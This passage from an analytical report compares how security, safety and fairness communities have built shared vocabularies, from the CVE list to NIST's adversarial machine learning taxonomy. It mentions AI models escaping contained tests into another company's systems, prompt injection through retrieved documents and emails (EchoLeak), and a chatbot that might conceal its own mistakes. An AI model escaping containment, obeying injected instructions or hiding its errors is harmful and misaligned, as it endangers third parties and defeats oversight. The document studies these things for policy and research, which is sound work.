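Whether the Act applies depends on what counts as "testing". The Act exempts research, testing and development on models not yet on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers both incidents. The exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026), a legal news service, points out that nobody knows how this applies when a model escapes from a test that was supposed to be contained.

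The Act's literal wording gives the lawyers' argument some support. It defines real-world testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory to gather data. Nobody intended these models to enter another company's systems, so their escape is not obviously a real-world test, even though it had victims.

The Commission has a better argument in another part of the law, which requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that stem from a model's development. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The argument would be strongest for a model already on sale when it escaped, because the exemption covers only the period before a model reaches the market. If the company had never sold the model, the duty might not yet have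 applied.

The exemption can also protect the wrong people. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that academics who publish a model alongside a paper, on a site such as Hugging Face, may be liable under the Act as companies are. If this argument and the lawyers' are both right, a student who uploads a harmless model could have more duties than a company whose unreleased model broke into the site.

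Defining "testing" would not end this dispute, although it looks like one about words, because the two sides would still disagree about whether OpenAI and Anthropic should answer to the Commission. A court may have to choose one meaning, and that choice could decide who is responsible. A legal definition binds the regulator until somebody changes it. The names of the British and American institutes had no such force, since a minister could describe almost any work as "security".

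Politics could decide the matter before a court does. The companies are American, and in Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026), Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, warned that Washington might treat enforcement as an attack on US commercial interests. If the Commission holds back for that reason, a clearer exemption would make no difference. If it goes ahead and loses in court, lawmakers could rewrite the exemption, much as they added the ban on sexual images within seven months of the Grok scandal. But a new rule would normally apply only to later escapes, so Hugging Face and the other organisations would have to rely on other laws. Hacking laws usually require a person who intended to break in, and there may have been no such person in these cases.

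## Earlier fields in which separate communities came to share a vocabulary

Researchers usually have to persuade one another to use words in the same way. Engineers who build fault-tolerant computers worked out common terms with security researchers, makers of security tools agreed on names for software flaws, and disaster researchers and climate scientists agreed on a definition of risk. The US Census Bureau had less success when it changed how it protects people's privacy, because its computer scientists and the people who use its data meant different things by "privacy" and "error".

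### Faults and attacks

Fault-tolerance engineers keep computers working when parts break. A satellite's computer, for example, may store three copies of a number and take a majority vote in case radiation alters one. The field developed separately from computer security. Fault-tolerance engineers traced failures to faults, while security researchers traced breaches to attacks.

In 1980 two professional bodies for fault-tolerant computing set up a joint committee on terminology. A 1992 book in five languages added malicious faults to its scheme. The best-known version appeared in 2004 in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, where Avižienis, Laprie and two colleagues tried to document a "minimum consensus" among the specialties. Of the four, Carl Landwehr came from computer security and the others from fault tolerance.

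Three of their terms form a chain of cause and effect:

- A fault is the known or presumed cause of an error.
- An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure.
- A failure is an event in which the service that users receive departs from correct service.

A fault can lie dormant for years, and an error can disappear before any user notices it. One system's failure is also a fault for any system that relies on it, so the chain can continue. In this scheme, a vulnerability is an internal fault that lets something outside harm the system, and an attack is a malicious external fault.

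Suppose a programmer forgets to make a hospital's booking program check the length of patients' names. If a receptionist accidentally pastes a whole letter into the name field, the text spills into memory that the program needs for something else. An attacker could exploit the same omission by entering a long "name" that contains instructions for the computer.

| | Accident | Attack |
|---|---|---|
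| Internal fault | Missing length check | Missing length check |
| External fault | Receptionist pastes a letter | Attacker enters hidden instructions |
| Error | Overwritten memory | Overwritten memory |
| Failure | Patients can't book | The program sends the attacker the patient list |

Deswarte and Powell drew the same kind of parallel in *MAFTIA concepts*, written for a European research project that ran from 2000 to 2002. A cosmic ray can disrupt a satellite's computer if the computer lacks shielding, and an attacker can get into a system if one of its accounts still has the default password. In both cases, an outside event does harm only because of an internal weakness.

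This gave security researchers a wider choice of remedies. Avižienis and colleagues list four: preventing, removing, forecasting and tolerating faults. Most security products tried to prevent faults by keeping intruders out. The chain draws attention to what can still be done once an intruder is in. The booking program, for instance, could detect that its memory had changed and return to an earlier state before sending anything.

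The chain also showed that "intrusion detection system" was often a misleading name. Dacier, in *On the Resilience of the Dependability Framework* (2011), pointed out that most such systems detected attacks, whether or not these succeeded. An intrusion occurs only when an attack exploits a vulnerability. The difference mattered for Stuxnet, a worm that sabotaged industrial equipment, probably in Iran. Once inside, Stuxnet reprogrammed the equipment through engineers' usual software for the job, so there was no further attack to detect. Dacier wanted detectors to look for errors in the system's state instead.

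By adopting a shared vocabulary, security researchers risked losing the distinction between random faults and deliberate attacks. In *Merging Paradigms of Survivability and Security*, McDermott, Kim and Froscher (2003) personified random faults as "gremlins", which strike anywhere but have no plan, and contrasted them with skilled intruders. Suppose a hospital keeps three copies of its patient list, each with a one-in-a-hundred chance of being lost in a given year. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all three that year is one in a million. But an intruder who can destroy one copy can probably destroy the others in the same way, so the calculation no longer holds.

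Extra copies also don't keep the list secret, because a thief needs only one. McDermott and colleagues concluded that one community could call a system survivable when the other would not. They also criticised security researchers, whose designs often relied on a few trusted components and didn't allow for one of them simply breaking.

Avižienis and colleagues admit that they did not give confidentiality the attention it deserves. Their vocabulary can also add to the confusion it was meant to reduce, because it gives the established security term "threat" a new meaning. In security, a threat is something that might happen, but they use the word for faults, errors and failures, including those that have already happened.

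Sharing terms did not stop people from designing for both accidental faults and deliberate attacks. Deswarte and Powell describe an earlier project, Delta-4, that split files into fragments and stored them at several sites, so that a thief who broke into one site would get only pieces. *Model-based evaluation*, a survey from 2004, found that much, but not all, of the analysis developed for dependability could transfer to security.

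It is hard to tell how far the vocabulary changed security research. Dacier writes of its "wide acceptance" around the world, but he had worked on the same European project as Deswarte and Powell, and his chapter appeared in a book honouring Brian Randell, one of the taxonomy's four creators. Dacier also reports that security researchers had barely studied diagnosis, isolation and other ways to stop a fault from recurring. Seven years after the taxonomy appeared, the fields shared a set of terms but still used rather different methods.

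The taxonomy's term "inconsistent failure" could interest fairness researchers. It means a failure that users experience differently, and some of them may get correct service. Engineers mostly use the term for computers that send conflicting messages, but it would also fit a medical chatbot that gives worse advice in one dialect.

### One name for each software flaw

In the late 1990s, people who bought several security tools often couldn't tell whether two of them were reporting the same flaw. *Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities* (Mann and Christey, 1999) describes this problem at MITRE, a non-profit that gives the US government technical support. One flaw, discovered in 1991, let outsiders get into shared files by guessing an identifier. One database listed it as "nfs-guess", a scanning program reported it as "NFS file handle guessing check", and an official advisory covered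 it together with other flaws under the title of a software patch. Another flaw had ten names, according to Route Fifty's *Mitre publishes a dictionary of security threats* (2000).

Part of the trouble was that security tools and databases used the word "vulnerability" for different things. Scanning programs listed the tests they could run, and intrusion detectors listed signs of attack, but both called their entries vulnerabilities. One database defined a vulnerability as a software fault, which left out secure software that somebody had set up badly.

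Mann and Christey proposed a public list in which each flaw would have only a unique name and a short description. Companies could keep their own definitions of a vulnerability, provided they linked their records to the list.

This also saved a great deal of work. To connect n databases directly, someone has to match up every pair:

number of matchings = n(n − 1) ÷ 2

Matching every pair of 20 databases directly takes 190 matchings, while matching each database to a common list takes 20. The common list loses some precision, because two databases may divide up the same flaws differently, and a direct comparison would show this better.

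Mann and Christey defended such a bare list with an example from chemistry. Antoine Lavoisier and his colleagues listed the 33 known elements in 1787, more than 80 years before Dmitri Mendeleev found a way to arrange them in a table. Chemists needed names to exchange the results the table depended on. Mann and Christey thought security specialists could likewise name flaws before agreeing on how to classify them.

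MITRE published the list, now called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), in September 1999 with 321 entries. Representatives of 19 organisations sat on its editorial board. Not everyone rushed to adopt it. *The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures taxonomy* (Doty, 1999) quotes a message from Marcus Ranum, whose company made an intrusion detector. He wrote that he probably wouldn't have his team rewrite its alerts unless there was "a huge demand", and that he expected other vendors to "wait and see".

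In *Use of the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Vulnerability Naming Scheme*, guidance from the US standards agency NIST, Mell and Grance described the CVE list as an emerging standard that the industry had widely accepted. By 2006 MITRE's programme for CVE-compatible tools included more than 230 products and services, according to Shostack + Friends Blog's *Happy Birthday, CVE!* (2006). CVE names work much like the specimen labels at the Berkeley museum, since a scanner company, a software maker and a hospital's technicians can all use the same name for different purposes.

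The list's success has made it expensive to maintain. It gained more than 40,000 entries in 2024. In April 2025 MITRE warned that its government contract to run the programme would end the next day, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) extended the contract at the last moment. In June 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that a planned amendment to the yearly defence bill would write CISA's role into law. By August officials were warning Congress that rigid rules could make the programme less able to adapt (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*).

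CISA has also tried to improve the entries themselves. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reports that experts were sceptical of the plan CISA published in September, partly because it did not deal with the identifiers for the affected software. After 27 years a flaw has one name, but it can still be hard to tell which products have it. In November CISA followed with a new framework for the programme, which *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) covers.

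CVE is the clearest success of the four cases, but its task was easier than the one AI researchers face. The people who needed the list mostly worked in one field and agreed that flaws should be found and fixed. The list doesn't include a rating of how much each flaw matters, so they didn't have to agree on that.

### Two meanings of "vulnerability" to floods

Disaster researchers and climate scientists both study how floods and droughts hurt people, but for years they disagreed about what makes a place "vulnerable". Disaster researchers mostly meant the condition people are in before a disaster, such as being poor or living in flimsy houses. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, used a broader meaning in its 2007 report, in which vulnerability also depended on how much and how fast the climate would change.

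Two invented towns show how this could lead to opposite rankings.

| | Harbour town | River town |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a flood each year | 10% | 2% |
| Homes in the flood's path | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of a home's value lost in a flood | 20% | 80% |
| Expected loss each year | The value of 20 homes | The value of 16 homes |

A disaster researcher would call the river town more vulnerable because a flood there would do four times as much damage to each home. A climate scientist using the 2007 definition could say the same of the harbour town, where floods are more frequent and the expected loss is higher. If a fund promised money to "the most vulnerable", both towns could cite an expert to support their claim.

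The two communities had a chance to resolve this when specialists from both wrote an IPCC special report on extreme events and disasters, which Norway and the UN's disaster reduction office had proposed. The report, published in 2012, removed climate from its definition of "vulnerability", which became "the propensity or predisposition to be adversely affected". The IPCC's next full assessment, in 2014, described risk as the result of the interaction of hazard (the flood), exposure (the homes in its path) and vulnerability (how badly a flood damages them). In these terms both experts can agree that the river town is more vulnerable and the harbour town is at greater risk.

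The result resembles the engineers' chain, although the two groups developed their ideas separately. A hazard corresponds to an external fault, such as a cosmic ray, and a vulnerability corresponds to the missing shielding. Both groups made progress by using different names for the outside event and the internal weakness.

Ronald Estoque and colleagues concluded in 2023 that researchers who assess vulnerability had still not widely adopted the new definition. The definition also did not end the disagreement over remedies. Karen O'Brien and colleagues had argued in 2007 that the two meanings came from different ways of framing the problem. People who see vulnerability as what remains after the climate has changed and society has adapted tend to look for technical solutions such as sea walls, while those who see it as a social condition focus on poverty and power.

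### Probability words that readers took differently

Even when the writers of a report agree on what its words mean, readers may not understand them in the same way. The IPCC defines its expressions for probability exactly, so that "very likely", for example, means a chance of more than 90 per cent. For *Improving Communication of Uncertainty*, Budescu, Broomell and Por had people read sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and put numbers on these expressions. The readers' numbers differed significantly from the official ones.

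Budescu, Por and colleagues found much the same result worldwide in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), which tested 25 samples of people in 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers took the expressions to mean probabilities closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended, so they underestimated the chance of likely events and overestimated the chance of unlikely ones. A reader who takes "very likely" to mean 70 per cent leaves a 30 per cent chance that the event won't happen, three times the maximum that the IPCC's definition allows.

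Some participants saw the numerical range each time they saw the expression, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Budescu's summary for a meeting of the IPCC (2016) reports that these readers came closer to the official meanings and distinguished the expressions better. Verma, Howgego and Padma reported for SciDev.Net that only 40 per cent of people gave percentages that matched the definitions, even with the figures in front of them. Budescu suspected that people's opinions about the climate had influenced their answers, although the researchers had stressed that they weren't asking for opinions.

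These readers were members of the public. A fairness researcher reading a security paper would probably read definitions more carefully, but would also have stronger habits to overcome, because their own field already uses the same words every day. The experiments suggest that a definition next to the word will help more than a glossary at the back of a report, but will still fail with many readers.

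### Privacy and error in the US census

The US Census Bureau has to publish detailed population counts, and the law requires it to keep each person's answers confidential. In the censuses from 1990 to 2010, it did this partly by swapping some households' records with those of similar households elsewhere. It kept the details of the swapping secret, and most people who used the data gave it little thought.

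The Bureau's researchers then tested the protection by trying to reconstruct individual records from the tables published for 2010. They reported that, with the help of commercial data, they could correctly identify about 52 million people, or 17 per cent of the population. For 2020 the Bureau therefore turned to differential privacy, which computer scientists had invented in 2006. In its simplest form, the method has to satisfy this condition for every person and every result that might be published:

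P(result with the person's record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it)

P is the probability of publishing that result, and ε is a number the publisher chooses. If ε is 0.1, including someone's record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 11 per cent, so the result reveals little about that person. The publisher achieves this by adding random noise to the counts. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise.

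Users heard about the plan late. In July 2018 the Bureau asked them which data they used and for what, without saying that it was preparing a major change. Bouk and Boyd report in *Democracy's Data Infrastructure* that the Bureau's chief scientist, John Abowd, announced the new approach on a blog a month later.

The groups then found that they meant different things by "privacy". The computer scientists meant the condition above, which limits what anyone could learn from a person's record, whatever other data they had. Many users meant that nobody could in practice pick out a real person in the tables. Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper, who study populations, objected that many of the matches in the Bureau's test could have occurred by chance. This would be a serious objection to a claim about actual harm, but it matters less to someone who wants a guarantee against every possible attack.

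The word "error" caused as much trouble, because the size of an error depends on what one measures it against. Suppose 30 people live on a city block, the census records 28 of them, and the Bureau adds noise and publishes 31. A user who compares the published figure with the recorded one finds an error of three, while someone who could compare it with the true count would find an error of one. The noise brought this figure closer to the truth only by luck, and on average it makes figures less accurate.

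Boyd and Sarathy (2026), in *Differential Perspectives*, an essay first published in 2022, argue that when the Census Bureau began openly adding noise to its figures, it exposed the illusion that they were exact counts. The figures had always contained errors, but after the change users could no longer ignore the uncertainty, and they couldn't judge how good the data were. They lost trust in both the data and the Bureau.

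Boyd and Sarathy's essay started an argument about error. They criticised researchers who had tested the new method against earlier census data without recognising that those data were imperfect too. Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2022) disputed this account of their work in *The Essential Role of Policy Evaluation*. They had studied trial data from 2021 and found that the noise made it harder to draw voting districts with equal populations and tended to lower the counts in racially mixed areas. They replied that researchers can usefully compare two ways of protecting privacy without knowing the true population. They added that swapping had left each block's total population unchanged, so the earlier data were a better benchmark for those totals than Boyd and Sarathy implied.

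This part of the dispute was partly about wording. If both sides said "difference from the recorded count" or "difference from the true population", they could agree on many of the numbers. But they would still disagree about how much accuracy to give up for privacy and who should decide.

The failure was only partial. The Bureau released trial data so that users could see the effects of the noise, and after they complained it adjusted the method to make the figures more accurate. Alabama sued to stop the Bureau from using the method and lost, and in August 2021 the Bureau published the figures that states needed to redraw their districts. *Algorithmic Transparency and Participation through the Handoff Lens* (Abdu, Chambers and colleagues, 2024) notes that people often propose transparency and public participation as ways to preserve trust when governments adopt algorithms. The Bureau offered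 a good deal of both, but mostly after it had chosen the method.

### What the successful cases had in common

Five features might explain why some attempts worked better than others.

| | Faults and attacks | Software flaws | Climate risk | Census |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared task | In a few projects | Combining data from different tools | Writing a joint report | Little: the Bureau made the data and others used them |
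| Outside pressure | Little | From customers | From governments | From the law, deadlines and a lawsuit |
| Artefact in daily use | No | The CVE name | Not outside IPCC work | The tables, which were themselves in dispute |
| Bilingual people | Yes | Hardly needed | Yes | A few |
| Authority to maintain the terms | Committees without power | MITRE and its board | The IPCC | The Bureau, a party to the dispute |
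| Result | Common terms, few common methods | Very wide use | Agreed definition, slow adoption | Figures published, meanings still apart |

Authority alone isn't enough to create a shared vocabulary. The Census Bureau had more control over its data than any of the others had over their subject, yet it had the worst result. Mann and Christey had asked for a neutral authority, and the Bureau couldn't be neutral about a method it had chosen itself. A neutral authority still needs funding, as MITRE found in 2025.

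Outside pressure also differed: vendors had a reason to use the same names as their competitors because customers wanted compatible tools, whereas the Bureau's legal duties and deadlines gave it a reason to publish on time, whether or not anyone else had accepted its terms.

An artefact in daily use seems to matter more, because people discover their mistakes by using it. A technician who looks up the wrong CVE name gets a description of some other flaw and notices at once, whereas a newspaper reader who thinks "very likely" means 70 per cent gets no such correction. The CVE list also fits Galison's account of the radar laboratory, where a common language came from people who had to make their equipment work together. The fault taxonomy is closer to a committee's glossary, which on his account should achieve little, and it did achieve less than the CVE list.

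How much people had to agree on explains the results just as well. Users of the CVE list had to agree only on which flaw was which. The climate report required two communities to change a definition, and the census required people to accept a trade-off between accuracy and privacy. The attempts went better when people had to agree on less. The artefact may therefore have resulted from an easy problem rather than caused the success. Four cases are too few to separate the two explanations, let alone weigh five features against one another.

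The choice of cases also makes success look easier than it is, because vocabularies that catch on leave behind standards, databases and anniversary articles, and failed ones leave very little. Suppose 100 groups tried to create a common vocabulary, and 90 of them had a shared task. If nine of those 90 succeeded, and one of the other ten did, the success rate was 10% with or without a shared task. But nine of the ten successful groups had one, so someone who studied only the successes could easily conclude that it helped.

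People who took part in the successful efforts also wrote much of the evidence for their success. MITRE's staff described the confusion that their list was meant to end, and the best case for the fault taxonomy comes from its creators and a colleague. Budescu and colleagues tested readers of the IPCC's carefully defined words and found that most had not understood them as intended. Nobody seems to have run a similar test on the engineers who use "fault", "error" and "failure".

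Some attempts to create a shared vocabulary failed even for software flaws. Mann and Christey mention several efforts to agree on a full classification of vulnerabilities or a common format for describing them, none of which had produced a consensus by 1999. Those projects had much the same task, customers and experts as the CVE list, but they required people to agree on more.

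## Current attempts to build a shared vocabulary for AI risk

Attempts to build a common vocabulary for AI risk include dictionaries, an international assessment, forms for reporting flaws, a yearly conference and a software tool for regulators. All are partial, and AI has no equivalent of the CVE list of software flaws. Some of these attempts require people to agree on far more than others do.

### A dictionary for standards writers

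The most general vocabulary is standard 22989 (ISO/IEC, 2022), published jointly by two international standards bodies. It defines terms for AI as a whole, to help people write other standards and to support communication among "diverse, interested parties". The European edition, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2023), has the same text. National standards bodies in 34 countries had until the end of 2023 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards.

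Some of the definitions would surprise AI researchers. A system is "autonomous" only if it can change its goal or its intended domain of use without outside intervention, control or oversight. If it works without human intervention only under specified conditions, it is "automated". A coding agent that works all night on an assigned task is therefore automated, and would be autonomous only if it could replace that task with one of its own. Companies advertise the ability to work unattended as autonomy, while many safety researchers fear the ability of a system to change its own goals.

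ISO/IEC also tries to prevent the confusion over psychological words that Lasser-Chere and colleagues describe. Its entry for "knowledge" includes a note that the word does not imply understanding.

"Bias" has a broader meaning in these standards than in fairness research. *Operationalising AI bias standards* (Smith, 2023) quotes a definition of it as a systematic difference in the treatment of certain objects, people or groups. A spam filter is biased in this sense because it treats spam differently from other mail, so the standards use "unwanted bias" for the kind that raises questions of fairness. A fairness researcher who told a standards committee only that a model was biased would be claiming less than they intended.

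Robustness is harder to define. According to arc42, a reference site on software quality, a related ISO standard defines it as the extent to which an AI system stays functionally correct "under any circumstances". Taken literally, this definition would make U, the set of conditions in the robustness formula, include every possible condition, and hardly any system could pass. A draft ISO/IEC standard on neural networks defines a narrower term, "stability", as producing the same output under "specified perturbations". Anyone who uses this term must list the perturbations, so readers from other communities can see which ones are missing.

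There is some evidence that standards committees use the dictionary, standard 22989. The draft on neural networks takes its terms from it, and Smith shows that the standards on bias take their AI terms from it too. Committees on robustness and committees on fairness therefore share a source, but this doesn't show whether researchers outside the committees use it. The dictionary is also slow to change. A draft amendment, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025), adds generative AI but is listed for publication in March 2027, more than four years after the release of ChatGPT.

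### NIST's names for attacks

The security specialists rated a standard taxonomy as good value for money, and they already have a large part of one. NIST, the US standards agency, published the latest edition in March 2025 as *Adversarial Machine Learning*, which is also the title of the interview study by Kumar and colleagues. Two of its six authors worked at the American and British government institutes for AI safety and security, and two at the technology company Cisco.

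The taxonomy sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. These criteria cover most of what a security researcher means by "threat model", but the glossary has no entry for that term, or for "safety", "harm" or "robustness". Each kind of attack has an identifier, such as NISTAML.018 for prompt injection. For generative AI, prompt injection appears under four headings because an attacker can use it to disrupt a service, corrupt its answers, extract private information or get round restrictions on its use.

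The last of these, "misuse enablement", offers a way to classify misuse, which had caused trouble for other definitions. If a man tricks a chatbot into explaining how to poison his neighbour, the case belongs to security because he has circumvented a restriction, but it doesn't if the chatbot simply answers his question. The rule is clear, but it classifies the two cases differently even though the danger to the neighbour is the same.

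The taxonomy also lists "misaligned outputs" as an integrity violation, which the glossary defines as forcing a system to perform badly in a way that serves the attacker. The taxonomy borrows "misaligned" from safety researchers, who mostly use it for a model that pursues the wrong goal without anyone forcing it.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* treats fairness mainly as something that a defence can damage. It excludes flaws, such as inaccuracy, that cause failures without an adversary, but warns that systems built to resist attacks may be less accurate and less fair. It recommends measuring such properties together whenever someone proposes a new defence. A security team that followed this advice would need a measure of fairness, and probably someone who knew how to choose one.

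NIST planned to update the taxonomy every year, but the 2025 edition was still the latest in December 2026. Since June 2025, NIST's web page for *Adversarial Machine Learning* has carried a notice of an error on the page where the report's index of attacks begins. NIST left the correction to a future revision.

### One definition, three tests

The glossary's entry for "red teaming" shows how much a shared definition can cover. It describes "a structured testing effort, often adopting adversarial methods" to find flaws and vulnerabilities, including unforeseen or undesirable behaviour and risks from misuse. A hospital's contract might, for example, require its supplier to have a medical chatbot red teamed in this sense.

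1. A security researcher notices "vulnerabilities", turns to the index and chooses an attack. The researcher hides instructions in a document that the chatbot will retrieve, then checks whether it reveals another patient's records.
2. A safety researcher notices "unforeseen" behaviour and "misuse". This researcher checks whether the chatbot conceals its own mistakes during a long task and whether it will help someone make a poison.
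3. A fairness researcher notices "undesirable" and asks patients to put the same questions in standard English and in dialect. The definition allows this, but the index offers no method for it, because nobody is attacking the chatbot.

Any one of these tests would fulfil the contract, because "often" in the definition makes adversarial methods optional and "undesirable" does not specify to whom. All three researchers could approve the definition without noticing that they had planned different work, and a hospital that expected all three tests might get only one. The hospital would do better to list the tests in the contract.

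### Bias leaves the international assessment

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* tries to give governments a common account of the evidence. More than 100 experts guided it, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage as well as catastrophic risks. The 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and leaves the other subjects to assessments such as the one by the UN's scientific panel on AI.

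Bias lost its place even though fairness researchers who knew the subject well took part. Shalaleh Rismani, who helped write Shelby and colleagues' classification of social harms, was a core writer. Atoosa Kasirzadeh was in the writing group, and Alondra Nelson was a senior adviser.

The chair, Yoshua Bengio, explains that the team narrowed the scope after extensive consultation, because careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high. This division of labour is reasonable if readers know about it, but the report still has "AI safety" in its title, and the sentence saying it no longer covers bias is in a footnote. An official who read only this report would find sections on jobs and reliability but none on discrimination.

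The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also uses the term "systemic risks" differently from the EU's code of practice. The report divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and its systemic risks are effects on the labour market and on human autonomy. It puts the four systemic risks that are mandatory in the EU code under malicious use or malfunctions. Two people could therefore each claim to have covered a model's "systemic risks" without having looked at any of the same ones.

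### Reporting flaws as software companies do

Software companies have long had procedures for outsiders to report security flaws. In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues, who came from software security, machine learning, law, social science and policy, proposed something similar for general-purpose AI in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They called for a standard report form, legal protection for people who look for flaws in good faith, and a way to send each report to every company it might concern. Sharing reports matters because a trick that defeats one company's chatbot often works on another's.

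A "flaw" in their sense is broader than a vulnerability. The CVE programme counts a weakness as a vulnerability only if someone can exploit it to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. That covers some AI flaws, such as EchoLeak, which received a CVE identifier in 2025. It let an attacker extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an email with hidden instructions. A chatbot that gives worse advice in one dialect would not qualify, but someone could still file a flaw report about it.

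In a hypothetical test, a chatbot answers 2 of 100 harmful requests in English and 40 of the same 100 in Hausa. The tester records the model's version, the prompts, the company policy the answers break, how often the failure occurs and whom it affects. Security, safety and fairness researchers could then work from the same report.

| Step | Security | Safety | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Starts from | The prompts | The model's answers | The people affected |
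| 2. Checks | Whether an attacker who speaks no Hausa can do this with a translation program | Whether the answers would help someone cause serious harm | Whether Hausa speakers also get worse answers to harmless questions |
| 3. Asks for | A filter that blocks the requests | Safety training that carries over to other languages | Equal protection without more needless refusals |

If the company installs a filter, harmful answers in Hausa might fall from 40 to 3 while needless refusals of harmless questions rise from 4 in 100 to 20. The security researcher would consider the problem fixed, and the fairness researcher would file a second report. They could still disagree about whether the filter was an improvement, but both could rerun the same prompts on the same version, whereas the red-teaming definition gives them nothing comparable to check. They would then be arguing about 37 fewer harmful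 answers and 16 more refusals per 100 harmless questions rather than about whether the model was "safe".

An earlier trial shows that such a process can work on a small scale. At the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2024, 495 people looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model. Sean McGregor and colleagues report that a panel paid those who showed that the model's public documentation needed to change. This standard avoids arguments over what counts as harm, since any kind of flaw can make documentation wrong. But the trial took place at a security event, so it can't show whether safety and fairness researchers would adopt the same form.

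### A yearly meeting and a tool for regulators

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI includes safety and ethics in its name, but not security. It held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite the association's creation as a sign that people are already trying to bring the fields together. The best evidence that both safety and ethics researchers attend the conference is indirect, because it comes from Bo and colleagues having found most of their survey participants there. Nobody has tested whether attendees come to use words in the same way.

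Another attempt comes from the regulatory sandboxes that the EU's AI Act requires every member state to set up. In a sandbox, a public authority supervises a company while it develops or tests an AI system. *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* (Landa-Oregi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for the companies, technical testers and regulators who meet there. Groups use a boundary negotiating artefact, a term from the researcher Charlotte Lee, to work out a common meaning before they have a settled boundary object.

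A company first describes its system and what it is for. The tool then helps it choose tests from a catalogue, runs them, shows the results on a dashboard where everyone can comment, and produces a report. The comments matter because a score means little without context. A program that detects objects with 99 per cent accuracy may be good enough for a security camera but not for spotting pedestrians from a self-driving car.

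The designers showed the tool to people in three rounds:

- They presented the concept to ten people at a technology conference. Only the technical users understood it.
- They demonstrated a prototype to 40 people at an AI festival and 60 at a workshop that included regulators. It was still too technical, and some users could not work out how to classify their own systems.
- They added a form for classifying systems and simple checklists for those that need no technical tests, then showed the result to about 70 people. Technical and non-technical users both received it well.

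The improvement is believable, but there is little evidence for it. The designers collected informal feedback on their own tool, and confidentiality agreements prevent them from publishing what individual participants said. Landa-Oregi and colleagues state that nobody has yet used the tool over time in a working sandbox. People can also like a dashboard but misread it. A stricter test would be to show a regulator and a developer the same results separately and ask each whether the system should pass.

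### Which attempts people use

| Attempt | Evidence of use | More than one community? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Other standards take their terms from it | Yes, among standards writers |
| NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* | Security and safety institutes helped write it | Two as authors; unknown as users |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Experts from several fields wrote and reviewed it | Yes as authors, but without bias as a subject |
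| Flaw reports | One trial; CVE identifiers for some AI flaws | Mostly security |
| Association for Safe and Ethical AI | Its conference | Safety and ethics |
| Sandbox tool | Demonstrations to about 180 people | Companies, testers and regulators |

There is no evidence that any of these attempts is in daily use by all three research communities. CVE identifiers come closest, but for AI they serve mainly one community. The association's conference is the clearest evidence of contact between two communities, but they spend only a few days together there. A jointly written document is weaker evidence, because its contributors may never need its terms again.

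### Joining problems

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish three ways to bring the fields together: linking the communities through shared institutions and personal contacts, reconciling the moral and political values behind their priorities, and finding problems that both fields need to solve. They favour the third because the fields' different priorities and sources of money may make linking them infeasible, and because a "forced synthesis" could weaken lines of research that are worth keeping separate.

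They suggest workshops where the two sides debate, red-teaming across the fields, and tests that both help design. They expect that work on common problems may also bring people together, though they do not claim that collaboration is the best way to handle every tension. Their 59 bridging papers show such work is possible. Showing that it solves problems better than separate work would require comparing the results.

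The Hausa report shows the idea's appeal, because three researchers could work on one problem without agreeing on why it mattered. But researchers can agree to work on a problem and still disagree about what would solve it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list "opaque models" among the problems that both fields work on. A safety researcher might consider this problem solved once an auditor could tell whether a model was deceiving its users, while a fairness researcher might want a rejected loan applicant to get an explanation good enough to challenge the decision. A joint project could meet the auditor's need without helping the applicant.

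A team can guard against this by having each side write down, before the work starts, what result would count as success. If the answers differ, the team has two problems that may share some methods. Standards writers sometimes record differences in how words are used in a similar way. ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary for systems in general, keeps several definitions of some terms for different domains. Readers have to check which definition applies, but they can see that there is more than one.

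A second objection is that whoever writes the definitions gains power, because everyone else has to translate into them. A fairness researcher would have to identify an attacker to enter a complaint about unequal service in NIST's taxonomy. The first version of the sandbox tool made sense only to people like its builders. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh themselves warn that when fields merely coexist, one side may invoke the other's concerns as cover without changing its own methods or priorities. The same could easily happen in a joint project if one side controlled the money.

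But the stronger group doesn't always win. Engineers at the radar laboratory Galison studied changed how the more prestigious physicists calculated. In AI, the abstracts of safety papers have moved towards the language of ethics, though AI writing tools may explain part of the change. Over roughly the same period, the international assessment, the British institute and the EU's code all gave discrimination less prominence. Fairness researchers may therefore be influencing how other people write about risk without gaining much say over which risks those people study.

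Flaw reports raise the question of power because the company that receives a report normally decides whether the flaw breaks its policy and when to close the case. In the Hausa example, the company could accept the first report and reject the second. A public register of reports would make such choices visible, but somebody independent of the companies would have to run it.
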